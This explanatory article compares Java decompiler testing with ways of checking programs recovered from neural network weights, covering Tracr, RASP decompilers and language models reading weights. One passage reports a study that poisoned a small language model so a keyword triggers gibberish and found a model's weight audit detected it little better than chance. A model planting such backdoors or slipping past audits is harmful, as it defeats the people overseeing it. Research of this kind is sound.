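# Testing whether a program recovered from a neural network behaves like the network

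## Background: decompilers, neural networks and programs recovered from them

A decompiler turns compiled code back into source code that a person can read. Researchers have recently built something similar for neural networks. Their methods take a small network, stored as a long list of numbers, and produce a short program meant to describe what the network computes. Anyone who wants to rely on the recovered program must first check whether it behaves like the network.

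Software engineers face the same problem with decompilers and have developed tests for it. Papers on neural networks do not use those tests by name, but several report measures that correspond to them fairly closely, and any comparison between the two fields has to rely on that correspondence.

### What a compiler discards

Programmers write source text in a language such as Java or C, and a compiler translates it into lower-level instructions that a machine can run. A C compiler produces the processor's own instructions. A Java compiler produces an intermediate code, called bytecode, that another program, the Java Virtual Machine, executes. Early in the process, the compiler parses the text into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program as nested constructs. For the line `total = price + 2 * tax`, the top of the tree is an assignment, which contains the name `total` and an addition.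 The addition contains `price` and a multiplication. The tree doesn't record spacing or line breaks, so comparing trees is a better way to measure how much two programs differ than comparing raw text.

Compiling a program loses information. For programs written in C, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the losses. Java compilation can alter loops and local variable names, and *The Strengths and Behavioral Quirks of Java Bytecode Decompilers* (Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues, 2019) describes a small example from a real library, a method that converts a character to a base-16 digit and raises an error if it can't. The programmer had built part of the error message from a named constant, `URLCodec.RADIX`. Since that constant always equals 16, the compiler put "16" directly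 into the message and dropped the name. It also dropped the keyword `final`, which the programmer had used to mark a variable that must not be reassigned.

Bytecode doesn't show whether the programmer typed 16 or a name that stood for 16, so a decompiler has to guess, and different decompilers guess differently. For the same method, Fernflower treated a series of string-building calls as the compiler's usual translation of a plus sign and restored the plus sign, while Dava left the calls as they were. Both outputs compile and behave like the original, but neither matches what the programmer wrote.

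Whether such a difference matters depends on why someone wanted the code. People have built decompilers since the 1960s, mostly for cases where the source code is missing, as it usually is with malware. An analyst without the source can manage without the original variable names but needs the recovered code to behave like the original. One way to check this is with a test suite, a collection of inputs and expected results that programmers keep to catch mistakes. If the original program has one, the recovered code should pass it too. Harrand and colleagues graded eight Java decompilers partly this way.

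### What a neural network is, and why its weights are hard to read

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A basic layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". A few layers stacked together can compute a very complicated function, but once the weights are fixed, so is the output for every possible input. In ordinary training, an algorithm starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the outputs fit a body of data.

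Two designs come up repeatedly in work on recovered programs. A recurrent network takes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, write it in two equations:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)

Here x_i is the i-th input, h_i the hidden state after that input, and y_i the output. The functions f and g are themselves small networks. If the task is to add two binary numbers digit by digit, the hidden state has to hold the carry.

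A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in the whole sequence at once. It splits the input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and gives each position a list of numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. The layers add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, from which later layers take their inputs.

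None of these numbers is labelled. A less obvious difficulty is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, as Michaud and colleagues explain for recurrent networks. If the update is h_i = W h_{i−1} + V x_i + b, we can choose any invertible matrix A and store Ah in place of h. We then replace W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV and b with Ab, and have the output function g multiply by A⁻¹ first. Every output stays the same, but the weights may look completely different. Random initialisation in effect picks one of these versions at random, which is why the weights of even a tiny network that has learned a simple rule tend to look like noise. In transformers, several attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) may also write into the same part of the residual stream, which *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) gives as one reason it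 is hard to follow what any single head contributes.

### RASP and Tracr

To reason about transformers without handling raw weights, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), whose operations mirror what a transformer's layers can do. Most RASP variables hold one value per position in the input. Arithmetic on each position separately corresponds to the feed-forward step. A pair of operations, `select` and `aggregate`, corresponds to attention. This program, in the version that Friedman and colleagues use in their slides, reverses a sequence:

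```
opp = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Take the input "hey". Its length is 3 and its `indices` are 0, 1, 2, so `opp` holds 2, 1, 0: for each position, the position at the opposite end. The second line compares every index with every value of `opp` and produces a three-by-three grid that is true only where the two are equal. In the first row the only true entry is in the third column, so the first position of the output looks to the third position of the input. The last line fetches the tokens that the grid picks out, and the result is "yeh". (Where a row picks out several positions, `aggregate` averages their values.)

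*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler, built at Google DeepMind, that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler first lays out the program's operations as a graph and determines which values each variable could take. It then converts each operation into an attention block or a feed-forward block, assigns the blocks to layers, and writes out the weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare the stages to ordinary compilation, with RASP as the source language, an intermediate language named Craft as the assembly code, and the weights as the machine code.

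Each program variable has its own place in the compiled transformer's residual stream. One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled transformer keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds this fraction. Someone who knows the layout can say what each of the 14 numbers means.

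### Trained and compiled networks

This is very rarely possible with a neural network, because it requires a program that existed before the network did. A compiled network is one whose weights a person or tool wrote to carry out a program or design fixed beforehand. A trained network gets its weights from fitting data, with no prior program.

The weights of compiled and trained networks look different. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that play the arcade game Breakout. The language model GPT-6 Astra had settled on a strategy for one of them and then written its weights directly, so that network counts as compiled in the sense above. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights, about 4%, are nonzero, and these have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights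 are nonzero, the median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to translate Tracr's weights back into RASP. They describe the same contrast and count it among the obstacles to using their method on trained networks.

For testing, the difference in origin matters more than the difference in appearance. When a Java decompiler guesses a variable name, a researcher who kept the source code can check the guess against the original name. Slides by Friedman and colleagues show the equivalent for networks by printing, next to the reversal program above, a recovered version that is identical except that `opp`, `flip` and `reverse` have become `var0`, `attn` and `output`. But when they trained a network to reverse sequences, the best program they obtained had 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning, and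 there was no original program to compare it with. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr with this problem in mind, since the "program" an ordinary transformer learns is unknown, so it is often unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded.

### Routes from weights to code

Friedman and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by constraining a transformer during training so that its final weights encode discrete choices, which they then translate mechanically into Python. This doesn't help with a network that has already been trained in the usual way.

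Michaud and colleagues start from a recurrent network trained without such constraints. Its hidden states often fall into a few tight clusters (four for binary addition), so the researchers treat the network as a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a limited number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. The researchers then search for short formulas that reproduce the table and put the formulas into a Python program.

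In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a whole transformer as an enormous program in a dialect of RASP, then cut every part whose removal barely changes the output. The remaining program is often short and readable if the network can handle inputs longer than those it trained on. The method fails to produce such a program for networks that can't, so a readable program may not always exist.

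The newest approach is to give the network's weights to a language model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, without tools, the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network, and it named the game. Goworek and colleagues went further and had two language models write Python programs from the weights of networks like the Breakout player.

### The question, and what depends on it

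Let N be the network, P the recovered program and D the input domain, which is the set of inputs on which the two are supposed to agree. P is behaviourally equivalent to N on D if P(x) = N(x) for every x in D.

The definition leaves open the domain and what counts as the network's answer. The three-line reversal program works on a sequence of any length, but Tracr compiles it for a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, so equivalence can only mean agreement up to that length. A transformer typically produces a score for each possible token, while a program may produce just one token. Huang and colleagues take the highest-scoring token as the network's answer.

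N(x) is also whatever the network returns, right or wrong. Goworek and colleagues had programs recovered from weak Breakout networks as well, including one that scored a single point, while Astra's scored around 500. The recovered programs reproduced that network's poor play, whereas a program that played well would have described it badly.

A program that fails this standard can do more harm than having no program, because people tend to trust readable code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models as decompilers of ordinary software, warns that they can produce code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the original did. The risk looks at least as great with neural networks, judging by how language models describe weights in plain English. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers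 and asked what they had learned to recognise. One classifier sorted satellite images into land types such as forest and water, with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described it as a classifier of animal photos and gave the label "frog" to an output whose score is raised by a feature that responds most strongly to trees.

Goworek and colleagues ran a test closer to a safety audit. They trained a small language model normally, then poisoned it with a little extra training so that a certain keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra compared the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean copy and identified the poisoned model in 7 of 10 runs, which is not clearly better than chance. It usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

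## The three tests and how they grade Java decompilers

Researchers who compared Java decompilers before 2019 judged by hand whether recovered code behaved like the original, which kept their studies small. Harrand and colleagues automated the judgement by using the 25,019 test cases that came with 14 open-source projects. They took 2,041 classes (the units that make up a Java program) from those projects and compared eight decompilers on them: CFR, Dava, Fernflower, JADX, JD-Core, Jode, Krakatau and Procyon.

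The researchers compiled the projects with both javac, the standard Java compiler, and ecj, the compiler from the Eclipse programming environment, because different compilers translate the same source into somewhat different bytecode. One project wouldn't build with ecj. Javac produced 2,041 compiled classes and ecj produced 1,887, for a total of 3,928.

### From source to bytecode and back

Every compiled class went through the same steps:

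1. A compiler turns the original source into bytecode.
2. A decompiler turns the bytecode back into Java source.
3. A comparison tool parses the original and the recovered source and counts the differences between their syntax trees.
4. The compiler from step 1 compiles the recovered source.
5. A tool called Jardiff compares the new bytecode with the original bytecode.
6. The project's own tests run on the new bytecode, using only those tests that exercise the class in question.

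If a step failed, the researchers skipped the later steps and marked their measurements as unavailable. They stopped the tests after 20 minutes, since recovered code can loop forever; the original suites took less than a minute. They also removed any test that the original program failed, because a perfect reconstruction could fail it too.

### What each test measures

Recovered code has *syntactic correctness* if a Java compiler accepts it without any error. This is a weak requirement. When CFR and Procyon can't decompile a method properly, they may replace its whole body with a single statement that raises an error, plus a comment explaining the problem, and the result still compiles. Whether code passes can also depend on the compiler. A follow-up paper, *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation* (Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues, 2020), describes a file recovered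 by CFR that javac accepted but ecj rejected, because ecj didn't allow an `@Override` annotation in that position for the version of Java in use.

*Syntactic distortion* is the smallest number of edits, such as deleting or moving a node, needed to turn the syntax tree of the original source into that of the recovered source. The reported scores divide this number by the number of nodes in the original tree, so a score of 0.05 means five edits per 100 nodes. Name changes don't count. Harrand and colleagues use the measure as a rough proxy for readability, assuming that readable output stays close to what the programmer wrote.

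The other measures concern behaviour. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two always behave alike, but some cases are easy. Recovered code has *strict equivalence* with the original if it recompiles to the same bytecode, ignoring the order of entries in the constant pool, a table where the compiled class keeps its names, numbers and text. The same instructions produce the same behaviour on every input, so no test is needed.

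A difference in bytecode doesn't show whether a decompiled program behaves differently from the original. When Harrand and colleagues recompiled CFR's version of one class, two blocks of instructions had changed places, a condition had been reversed to match, and a variable had a narrower type than before, but the class still behaved as it should. For cases like this, they use *semantic equivalence modulo inputs*, meaning that two programs produce equivalent outputs on a given set of inputs. In practice, they count recovered code as equivalent if it passes the original program's test suite.

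That working definition is slightly looser than the general one, because a test checks only what its author thought to check. *DecompileBench* (2025) points out that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, tend to compare returned values and miss other effects, such as changes to global state.

*Deceptive decompilation* is output that is syntactically correct but behaves differently from the original. Harrand and colleagues consider it worse than code that fails to compile, because it misleads an analyst who could still have learned something from broken code. They counted a class as deceptive if its recovered code compiled but failed the tests. Some wrong code will pass the tests, so their counts are minimums.

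### Where equivalence modulo inputs came from

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, devised the idea to find bugs in C compilers. Let P and Q be two programs and I a set of inputs that both accept. P and Q are equivalent modulo I if

P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

Programs that always behave alike meet this condition for any I. But two programs can meet it for a given I and still differ on an input outside I, as Le and colleagues state in their slides.

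This looseness is useful for testing compilers. A tester runs P on the inputs in I and records which lines never execute. Deleting some of those lines gives a new program Q, which must behave like P on I but may behave differently on other inputs. The tester then compiles both programs. If the compiled versions behave differently on an input in I, the compiler has a bug.

In one example from Le and colleagues, a short program has ten checks that each stop the program if a value is wrong. All the values are right, so none of the stopping commands ever runs. Their tool, Orion, deleted five of these commands. This made the function containing them small enough for the compiler Clang to copy its body into the place that called it, which brought two of Clang's optimisation steps into conflict. The compiled program then stopped with an error, even though every value was still correct in the source.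 In eleven months the method found 147 confirmed bugs in two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM (of which Clang is part), and 95 of them made the compiler produce wrong code.

Harrand and colleagues use the same relation to test decompilers. They trust the compiler and check whether the recovered program agrees with the original on I, whereas Le and colleagues built their programs to agree on I and used them to test the compiler. The relation lets programs behave differently on inputs outside I. This gave Le and colleagues a huge supply of test programs, but it limits the evidence about a decompiler, because recovered code that passes every test may still go wrong on an input that the suite leaves out.

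### Results

The table gives the main results for each decompiler, with one figure corrected from the follow-up.

| Decompiler | Compiles (of 3,928) | Passes tests (of 2,397) | Deceptive | Average edits per 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procyon | 3,281 (84%) | 1,869 (78%) | 33 | 8 |
| CFR | 3,097 (79%) | 1,713 (71%) | 22 | 5 |
| Fernflower | 2,663 (68%) | 1,435 (60%) | 21 | 8 |
| JADX | 2,736 (70%) | 1,408 (59%) | 78 | 7 |
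| JD-Core | 2,726 (69%) | 1,375 (57%) | 44 | 6 |
| Jode | 2,569 (65%) | 1,161 (48%) | 142 | 9 |
| Dava | 1,747 (44%) | 762 (32%) | 36 | 17 |
| Krakatau | 1,746 (44%) | 724 (30%) | 97 | 20 |

Procyon did best at producing valid code (84%) and at passing tests (78%). The first percentage is of all 3,928 compiled classes, while the second is of only the 2,397 containing code that at least one test runs. The other 1,531, whose behaviour was not tested, include interfaces with nothing to execute.

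Of CFR's 1,713 successes, 1,114 classes are strictly equivalent and 599 are equivalent modulo inputs. The test suite is the only evidence that the recovered code is right for those 599, about a third of the successes.

Most failures were easy to spot. Of the 528 tested classes that Procyon got wrong, 495 didn't compile and 33 were deceptive. Java's compiler checks types strictly, so it rejects much of the wrong code before it can run. Several of the methods for neural networks produce Python, which has much weaker checks at that stage, so a larger share of errors might get through.

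The measures rank the decompilers differently. JADX's output was slightly closer to the original text than Procyon's, at 7 edits per 100 nodes against 8, but JADX produced more than twice as many deceptive classes. CFR's output compiled less often than Procyon's, but was deceptive less often when it did compile. In the follow-up, the deceptive share was 1.27% for CFR and 1.74% for Procyon, among the tested classes for which each produced compilable code.

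Distortion scores are hard to compare because each decompiler's average covers only the classes it handled successfully. Krakatau and Dava produced valid code for fewer than half the classes, so their averages come from a different and perhaps easier selection. Dava's score is also high partly by design, because its developers didn't assume that the bytecode came from Java source and left some of the compiler's optimisations in place.

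All eight decompilers failed on 157 of the tested classes. For 134 of those, none produced code that compiled. Generics, which let a programmer write a class that works with many types of data, were a common cause. The Java Virtual Machine doesn't support them directly, so a decompiler has to work out where the source needed a type conversion.

The tools often failed on different classes, however, and at least one succeeded on 2,240 of the 2,397. In the follow-up, Harrand and colleagues therefore built Arlecchino, which tries to replace any method that has a compilation error with another decompiler's version. It recovered 59 of the remaining 157 classes well enough to pass their tests, and produced deceptive code for 11. When the order was changed to put CFR's output before Procyon's, 38 classes passed and it produced deceptive code for 4. A user who cares most about not being misled might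 prefer the changed order.

### A harmless difference and a harmful one

Two examples from the study show how little the distance between texts reveals about behaviour. The first is a small method that Fernflower decompiled. It takes two whole numbers, i and j. In outline, the original Java does this:

```
repeat forever:
    try:
        as long as i is below j:
            add 1 to j, then set i to (old j) / i
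    on an error:
        set i to 10
        continue    (go back to "repeat")
    break           (leave the "repeat" loop)
return j
```

Fernflower's version has the same behaviour but a different layout:

```
repeat forever:
    try:
        as long as i is below j:
            add 1 to j, then set i to (old j) / i
        return j
    on an error:
        set i to 10
```

The comparison tool moves the `return` node and deletes the `break` and `continue` nodes, for a total of three edits. The original tree has 104 nodes, so the distortion is 3/104, or about 2.9 edits per 100 nodes.

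Running the method by hand shows why the changes are harmless. With i = 0 and j = 3, the inner loop raises j to 4 and then tries to divide by zero, which causes an error. Both versions catch the error, set i to 10 and start again. Now i is larger than j, so the inner loop ends. The original then leaves the outer loop through `break` and returns 4, while Fernflower's version returns 4 immediately. The original needs `continue` to skip `break` after an error. Fernflower's version has no `break`, so its outer loop repeats without `continue`.

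The harmful example comes from Bukkit, a library for Minecraft game servers. One of its methods, `setServer`, stores a server object for the rest of the program to use, and it should refuse to replace one that is already there. Harrand and colleagues compare the original with JADX's output. Slightly shortened, the original is:

```java
public static void setServer(Server server) {
    if (Bukkit.server != null) {
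        throw new UnsupportedOperationException(
            "Cannot redefine singleton Server");
    }
    Bukkit.server = server;
```

Two different things here have the name `server`. `Bukkit.server` is a field, a variable that belongs to the class and keeps its value between calls. Plain `server` is the parameter, the object that the caller has just passed in. JADX shortened the field's name and so confused the two:

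```java
public static void setServer(Server server) {
    if (server != null) {
        throw new UnsupportedOperationException(
            "Cannot redefine singleton Server");
    }
    server = server;
```

This is valid Java, and the change is easy to miss. But the condition now checks whether the caller passed in a server, which any normal caller does, so the first call fails with an error that a server already exists. The last line should store the server, but it assigns the parameter to itself and stores nothing. All 11 tests that cover this code failed.

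A human reader would probably find JADX's version closer to its original than Fernflower's was, since the structure is intact and only two short expressions differ. Both versions compile, so telling them apart requires running the code.

Procyon made a similarly small mistake in a date-formatting class. The original has two methods with the same name, and one converts its argument to a more general type to call the other. Procyon dropped the conversion, so the method calls itself repeatedly until the program crashes.

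### Checking the figures

Some numbers in the text of the 2019 paper don't match its summary table. The text gives 83 deceptive results for Jode, 14 for CFR and 13 for Fernflower, while the table gives 142, 22 and 21. The follow-up explains that the table counts a class twice if the decompiler got it wrong from both compilers' bytecode. Jode must have got 59 classes wrong from both.

The original table wrongly lists 82 deceptive results for JD-Core, which the follow-up corrects to 44. The corrected figures are still slightly inconsistent, since JD-Core's 1,375 passes and 1,038 failures total 2,413, which is 16 more than the number of classes tested.

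For distortion, the text gives averages of 16 edits per 100 nodes for Dava and 15 for Krakatau, while the table gives 17 and 20. The follow-up repeats the text's figures without explaining the table's, so it isn't clear whether Dava's or Krakatau's output differs more from the source. CFR is at the low end, with about 5 edits per 100 nodes in both the text and the table.

The paper also gives two figures for Procyon's best rate of valid code. Procyon produced valid code for 85.3% of the 1,887 javac classes that ecj could also compile. The other figure, 85.7%, fits the full set of 2,041 javac classes. For ecj bytecode, the 2019 paper gives 82.2%, which the follow-up corrects to 81.2%. None of these discrepancies changes the overall result that Procyon and CFR did better than the three unmaintained tools (Jode, Dava and Krakatau).

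### What the method takes for granted

The study needs the original source text because it measures distortion from that text's syntax tree. Harrand and colleagues graded the tools on programs whose source they had, and a user without the source has to assume that the grades carry over to their own program. That assumption is reasonable if the programs and their compilers are similar, but it can easily fail. Procyon did worse on bytecode from ecj than from javac, partly because it could undo javac's way of handling certain private constructors but not ecj's, and its developers' test suite had contained no ecj output.

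The method also needs a compiler to turn the recovered source code back into bytecode. Recovered code is valid only if it compiles, and the resulting bytecode is what Jardiff compares and the tests run. Strict equivalence depends most on the compiler, since one that translates code differently from the original compiler could turn a perfect reconstruction into different bytecode. A program recovered from a network as Python can easily be run, but comparing it with the network's weights would require a tool that turns the program back into weights.

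It also needs a test suite written by people who knew the program's purpose. A suite supplies a choice of inputs and the right result for each. The results are fairly easy to replace, because anyone with the compiled program can run it and record what it returns. McDanel and Liu (2023), who used ChatGPT to decompile Java classes, generated their unit tests from the bytecode. With GPT-4, ChatGPT wrote more readable code than conventional decompilers, but its code passed slightly fewer of the tests. Harrand and colleagues suggest in their follow-up that someone studying an unfamiliar program will often have some inputs with known outputs, which could serve as a test suite.

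Good inputs are harder to find. The author of a date library knows that leap years cause trouble and writes tests for them, while a stranger might never try one. The number of tests also varied widely within the study. Commons Collections had 15,067 tests for 301 classes and Commons Imaging had 94 for 329, so a pass in Commons Imaging is much weaker evidence. A trained network also returns an output for any input it accepts, so it supplies the expected results. But it is harder to choose inputs that would expose a wrong program when nobody knows what rule the network has learned.

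## Networks compiled from a known program, where all three tests apply

The rule a compiled network follows is known, because the network was made from a program. A researcher can compile a RASP program with Tracr, hide the source, and run a decompiler on the weights to try to recover it. The researcher can then compare the recovered program with the source text and run the source to compare their behavior, as Harrand and colleagues did with the original Java.

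### A decompiler trained on random programs

Thurnherr and Riesen set up this experiment in 2024, using a neural network as the decompiler. It needed several hundred thousand examples of weights paired with code. Nobody had written that many RASP programs, so they generated the programs at random.

Their generator starts with a pool of two variables, the input tokens and their positions. It picks one of five operations, fills in the arguments from the pool, and adds the result to the pool as a new variable. Two of the operations, `Select` and `Aggregate`, are the pair used in the reversal program. `SelectorWidth` counts how many positions a selection picks out, `Map` applies a small function to every value in a sequence, and `SequenceMap` does the same to pairs of values from two sequences. After a while, the generator starts removing variables from the pool once it has used them. Most operations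 take several inputs and return one output, so the pool eventually shrinks to a single variable, which becomes the program's result.

The researchers threw out programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly, that would take minutes to compile, or that were longer than 15 lines. About 533,000 remained, each 5 to 12 lines long.

The decompiler is a transformer with two halves, adapted from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. One half takes in the compiled network's weight matrices, each flattened into a list of numbers and tagged with its layer and function. The other half writes the program one token at a time. Every line of code takes four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs, with blanks for unused inputs. This format rules out much invalid code, which gives the decompiler some help with syntactic correctness.

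### Scores on the three tests

Thurnherr and Riesen tried the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two modes. In autoregressive mode, it predicts each token from the weights and the tokens it has already written. In the other mode, it predicts each token from the weights and the true source up to that point, whatever it wrote itself. Their three main measures match the Java tests quite well:

| Measure | Nearest Java test | Autoregressive mode | Given the true source so far |
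|---|---|---|---|
| Output compiles | Syntactic correctness | 91% | 60% |
| Output is identical to the source | Zero syntactic distortion | 26% | 30% |
| Output behaves like the source | Semantic equivalence modulo inputs | 73% | 41% |

Only autoregressive mode resembles real use, since the other mode needs the source that the decompiler is supposed to recover. Giving the decompiler correct code at every step led to worse programs than giving it its own earlier output. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that this is because the decompiler can stay consistent with what it has already written.

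Suppose the source defines a variable `a` and then a variable `b`, but the two are independent and could be defined in either order. The decompiler defines `b` first. In autoregressive mode, it can then define `a`, and the program works. In the other mode, it next receives the source's first line, which defines `a`, so it predicts `b` again. The assembled program defines `b` twice but never defines `a`, and any later line that uses `a` fails.

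The same example shows why exact matches are slightly less common in autoregressive mode. An early, harmless difference from the source changes what follows, so the text no longer matches even if the program is right.

Compiling is weak evidence here that a program behaves like its source. In autoregressive mode, 18% of the outputs compile but behave differently from the source, which is about one in five of the programs that compile. Harrand and colleagues would call all of these programs deceptive. The corresponding share was below 2% for the Java decompilers CFR and Procyon. The two settings differ in many ways, but a decompiler that has learned from examples and writes in a format that allows few visible errors probably gives a user less warning of its mistakes.

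The 73% is also hard to interpret, partly because Thurnherr and Riesen don't describe the inputs used to measure it. In a sample of 10,000 programs from their dataset, they treated two programs as the same function if their outputs agreed on 1,000 generated sequences. By that standard, about 60% of the programs behaved like at least one other, although only about 5% had a duplicate with identical code. Randomly generated programs often do something very simple, which makes it easier to match a program's behaviour without understanding the network's weights.

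### Different text, same behaviour

Since 73% of the outputs behave like the source and only 26% are identical to it, nearly two thirds of the successful decompilations differ from the source in their text. In one of them, the two versions apply different functions to the variable `var4`. One uses `abs(x)`, which removes a minus sign, and the other uses `x if x > 0 else 0`, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The functions agree on every value `var4` can take, because `var4` comes from `SelectorWidth`, which counts positions, and a count is never negative.

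It's quite possible that no decompiler could have done better. Tracr works out which values a variable can take before it writes any weights, so it may well produce the same weights from both versions. Thurnherr and Riesen note that different programs in their dataset could compile to identical networks. If that happened here, compilation removed the choice between the two functions, just as it removed the name of the Java constant when the compiler replaced it with 16.

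A stronger check would be to compile the recovered program with Tracr and compare the new weights with the original ones. Matching weights would establish strict equivalence, applied here to weights instead of bytecode. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report this check, so we don't know how much of their 73% rests on test inputs alone.

The decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles. Even a correct program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person some minutes to work out, and according to the paper, it would be wrong to call such programs human-readable.

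### Making compiled networks look more like trained ones

Tracr's weights look very unlike trained ones, so Thurnherr and Riesen proposed practising on compressed Tracr networks, which contain some trained weights. Baker (2023), a Cambridge master's student, had tried this a year earlier in *Inverse Tracr*, training decompilers on three kinds of network, each less like Tracr's output than the one before.

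The starting point was ordinary Tracr networks. To make the compressed kind, Baker followed a suggestion by Tracr's developers and squeezed the residual stream, where Tracr gives every program variable its own place, to half its width. Let r be the compressed stream and f one of the blocks that Tracr wrote. A trained matrix W expands the stream before the block reads it, and its transpose Wᵀ compresses the block's output again:

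x = rW
r ← r + f(x)Wᵀ

The expansion can then be merged into the block's own weights. If an attention step multiplies x by a matrix Q, then (rW)Q = r(WQ), so the network can store the single matrix WQ. The result has the form of an ordinary transformer, but a single number in the stream may now carry parts of several variables.

Baker called the remaining kind natural. These networks started with every weight random, and each block was then trained to match the output of the corresponding block in a Tracr network.

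| Networks | Tokens correct | Programs with at least 70% of tokens correct | Whole program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from Tracr | 73% | 60% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Compressed | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 60% | 8% | 0% |

These scores all compare text, so the 73% here is unrelated to the 73% for behaviour above. They also penalize a missing line heavily, because every later line is then in the wrong position and can count as wrong, whereas the tree comparison for Java would count a few edits. Missing lines were common. Tracr can place parallel operations in the same feed-forward block, and the decompiler often missed a `Map` when the block also contained something else.

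The decline down the table is consistent with trained weights being harder to decompile, but it isn't clean evidence because the training sets also shrank, from about 900,000 examples to 150,000 distinct compressed networks and then 71,000 natural ones. The less tidy networks took a lot of resources to make, which limited how many there were to train on. The decompilers overfitted the smaller sets, and Baker wasn't sure how much of the drop compression itself caused.

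The natural networks are also an easier case than ordinarily trained networks, because they were trained to imitate a known program step by step. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its final answers, so it can reach them in any way.

Training also made the source program a less reliable answer key. A network compiled by Tracr carries out its source program exactly, but Baker accepted any compressed network that gave the same output as the Tracr original more than 90% of the time and had a low training error. A network that narrowly passed could disagree with its supposed source on almost a tenth of inputs. Scoring against that source would penalize a decompiler that described the network perfectly and give full marks to one that returned the source.

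### A Breakout network turned back into Python

Both of these projects trained a decompiler, whereas the newest work uses general-purpose language models. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of Breakout and had it write a network to play it, without training or trial runs. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after. Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while MIT's scored 517.

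The MIT network is the one with 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. It has 600 inputs, which record where each of six kinds of object is on a 10-by-10 grid. Two layers of 32 units follow, and then six outputs, one per possible move. Counting one weight per connection and one constant per unit gives

600×32 + 32 + 32×32 + 32 + 32×6 + 6 = 20,486.

Two language models independently turned Astra's Breakout network into Python. Both had been told not to run it. This instruction wasn't technically enforced, but another AI agent later checked the records and found no breach. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 states that Goworek and colleagues tested.

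The recovered programs also reproduced the weak networks' poor play, which suggests that the models didn't just write good Breakout programs from memory. They could have done so, since Astra's own Python player for the game scores 696, but no one could predict from general knowledge of Breakout which mistakes a particular bad network makes.

Goworek and colleagues don't say how they chose the 49,189 states. They do write that the recovered programs play "exactly the same games" as the network, which suggests that the states came from play. If so, positions that never arise when the network is in control went untested, and the programs could differ from it there. (How much a perfect score on that many states can establish is a question for the section on tested inputs.)

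On the other two Java tests, this case is weaker than the RASP experiments. The recovered programs ran, so they are valid, but there was no source text to compare them with. The closest substitute is Astra's design notes, which describe in English how the network should work. A reader can check whether a recovered program follows the same plan, but can't count the edits between the notes and a syntax tree. The notes also record what Astra intended, so if Astra got a weight wrong, an accurate decompilation would contradict them.

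### Why written networks are easy to read back

Astra's network behaves much like a program because its weights act as switches. For example, suppose a unit receives two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and computes max(0, 10a + 10b − 15). The result is 5 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. The unit therefore implements the condition "a and b", which can be written as a line of Python. Astra's units are easy to read this way because their weights are few and large. In a trained network, a unit may add up hundreds of small contributions, none of which decides the result alone.

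Goworek and colleagues found other signs that the models first devise a program and then translate it. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, could write a Python player that scored 580 at Breakout, but the network it wrote scored 31. Models could write strategies as code a generation before they could write them as weights. On handwritten digits, where nobody has a short program to translate, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, below the 82% of a simple classifier that compares each image with templates.

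Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, reached the same view using 20 unpublished games, which the language models can't have seen before. When the models designed their own networks for these games, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the nonzero weights were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the networks "programs in network form". Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, studied simpler control problems, such as getting an underpowered car up a hill, and found that every network Claude Opus 5.5 wrote or repaired used a textbook control rule. A decompiler with access to the same textbook rules has an advantage on networks like these.

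Networks with switch-like weights can make different decisions when run with slightly less precise arithmetic, a common way to save time on graphics processors. Lehmann tested this on 60 written networks of a fixed design, and 11 of them changed their decisions. A tester comparing a program with such a network therefore has to state the arithmetic as well as the weights, or the network's answer isn't well defined.

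### What happens with trained weights

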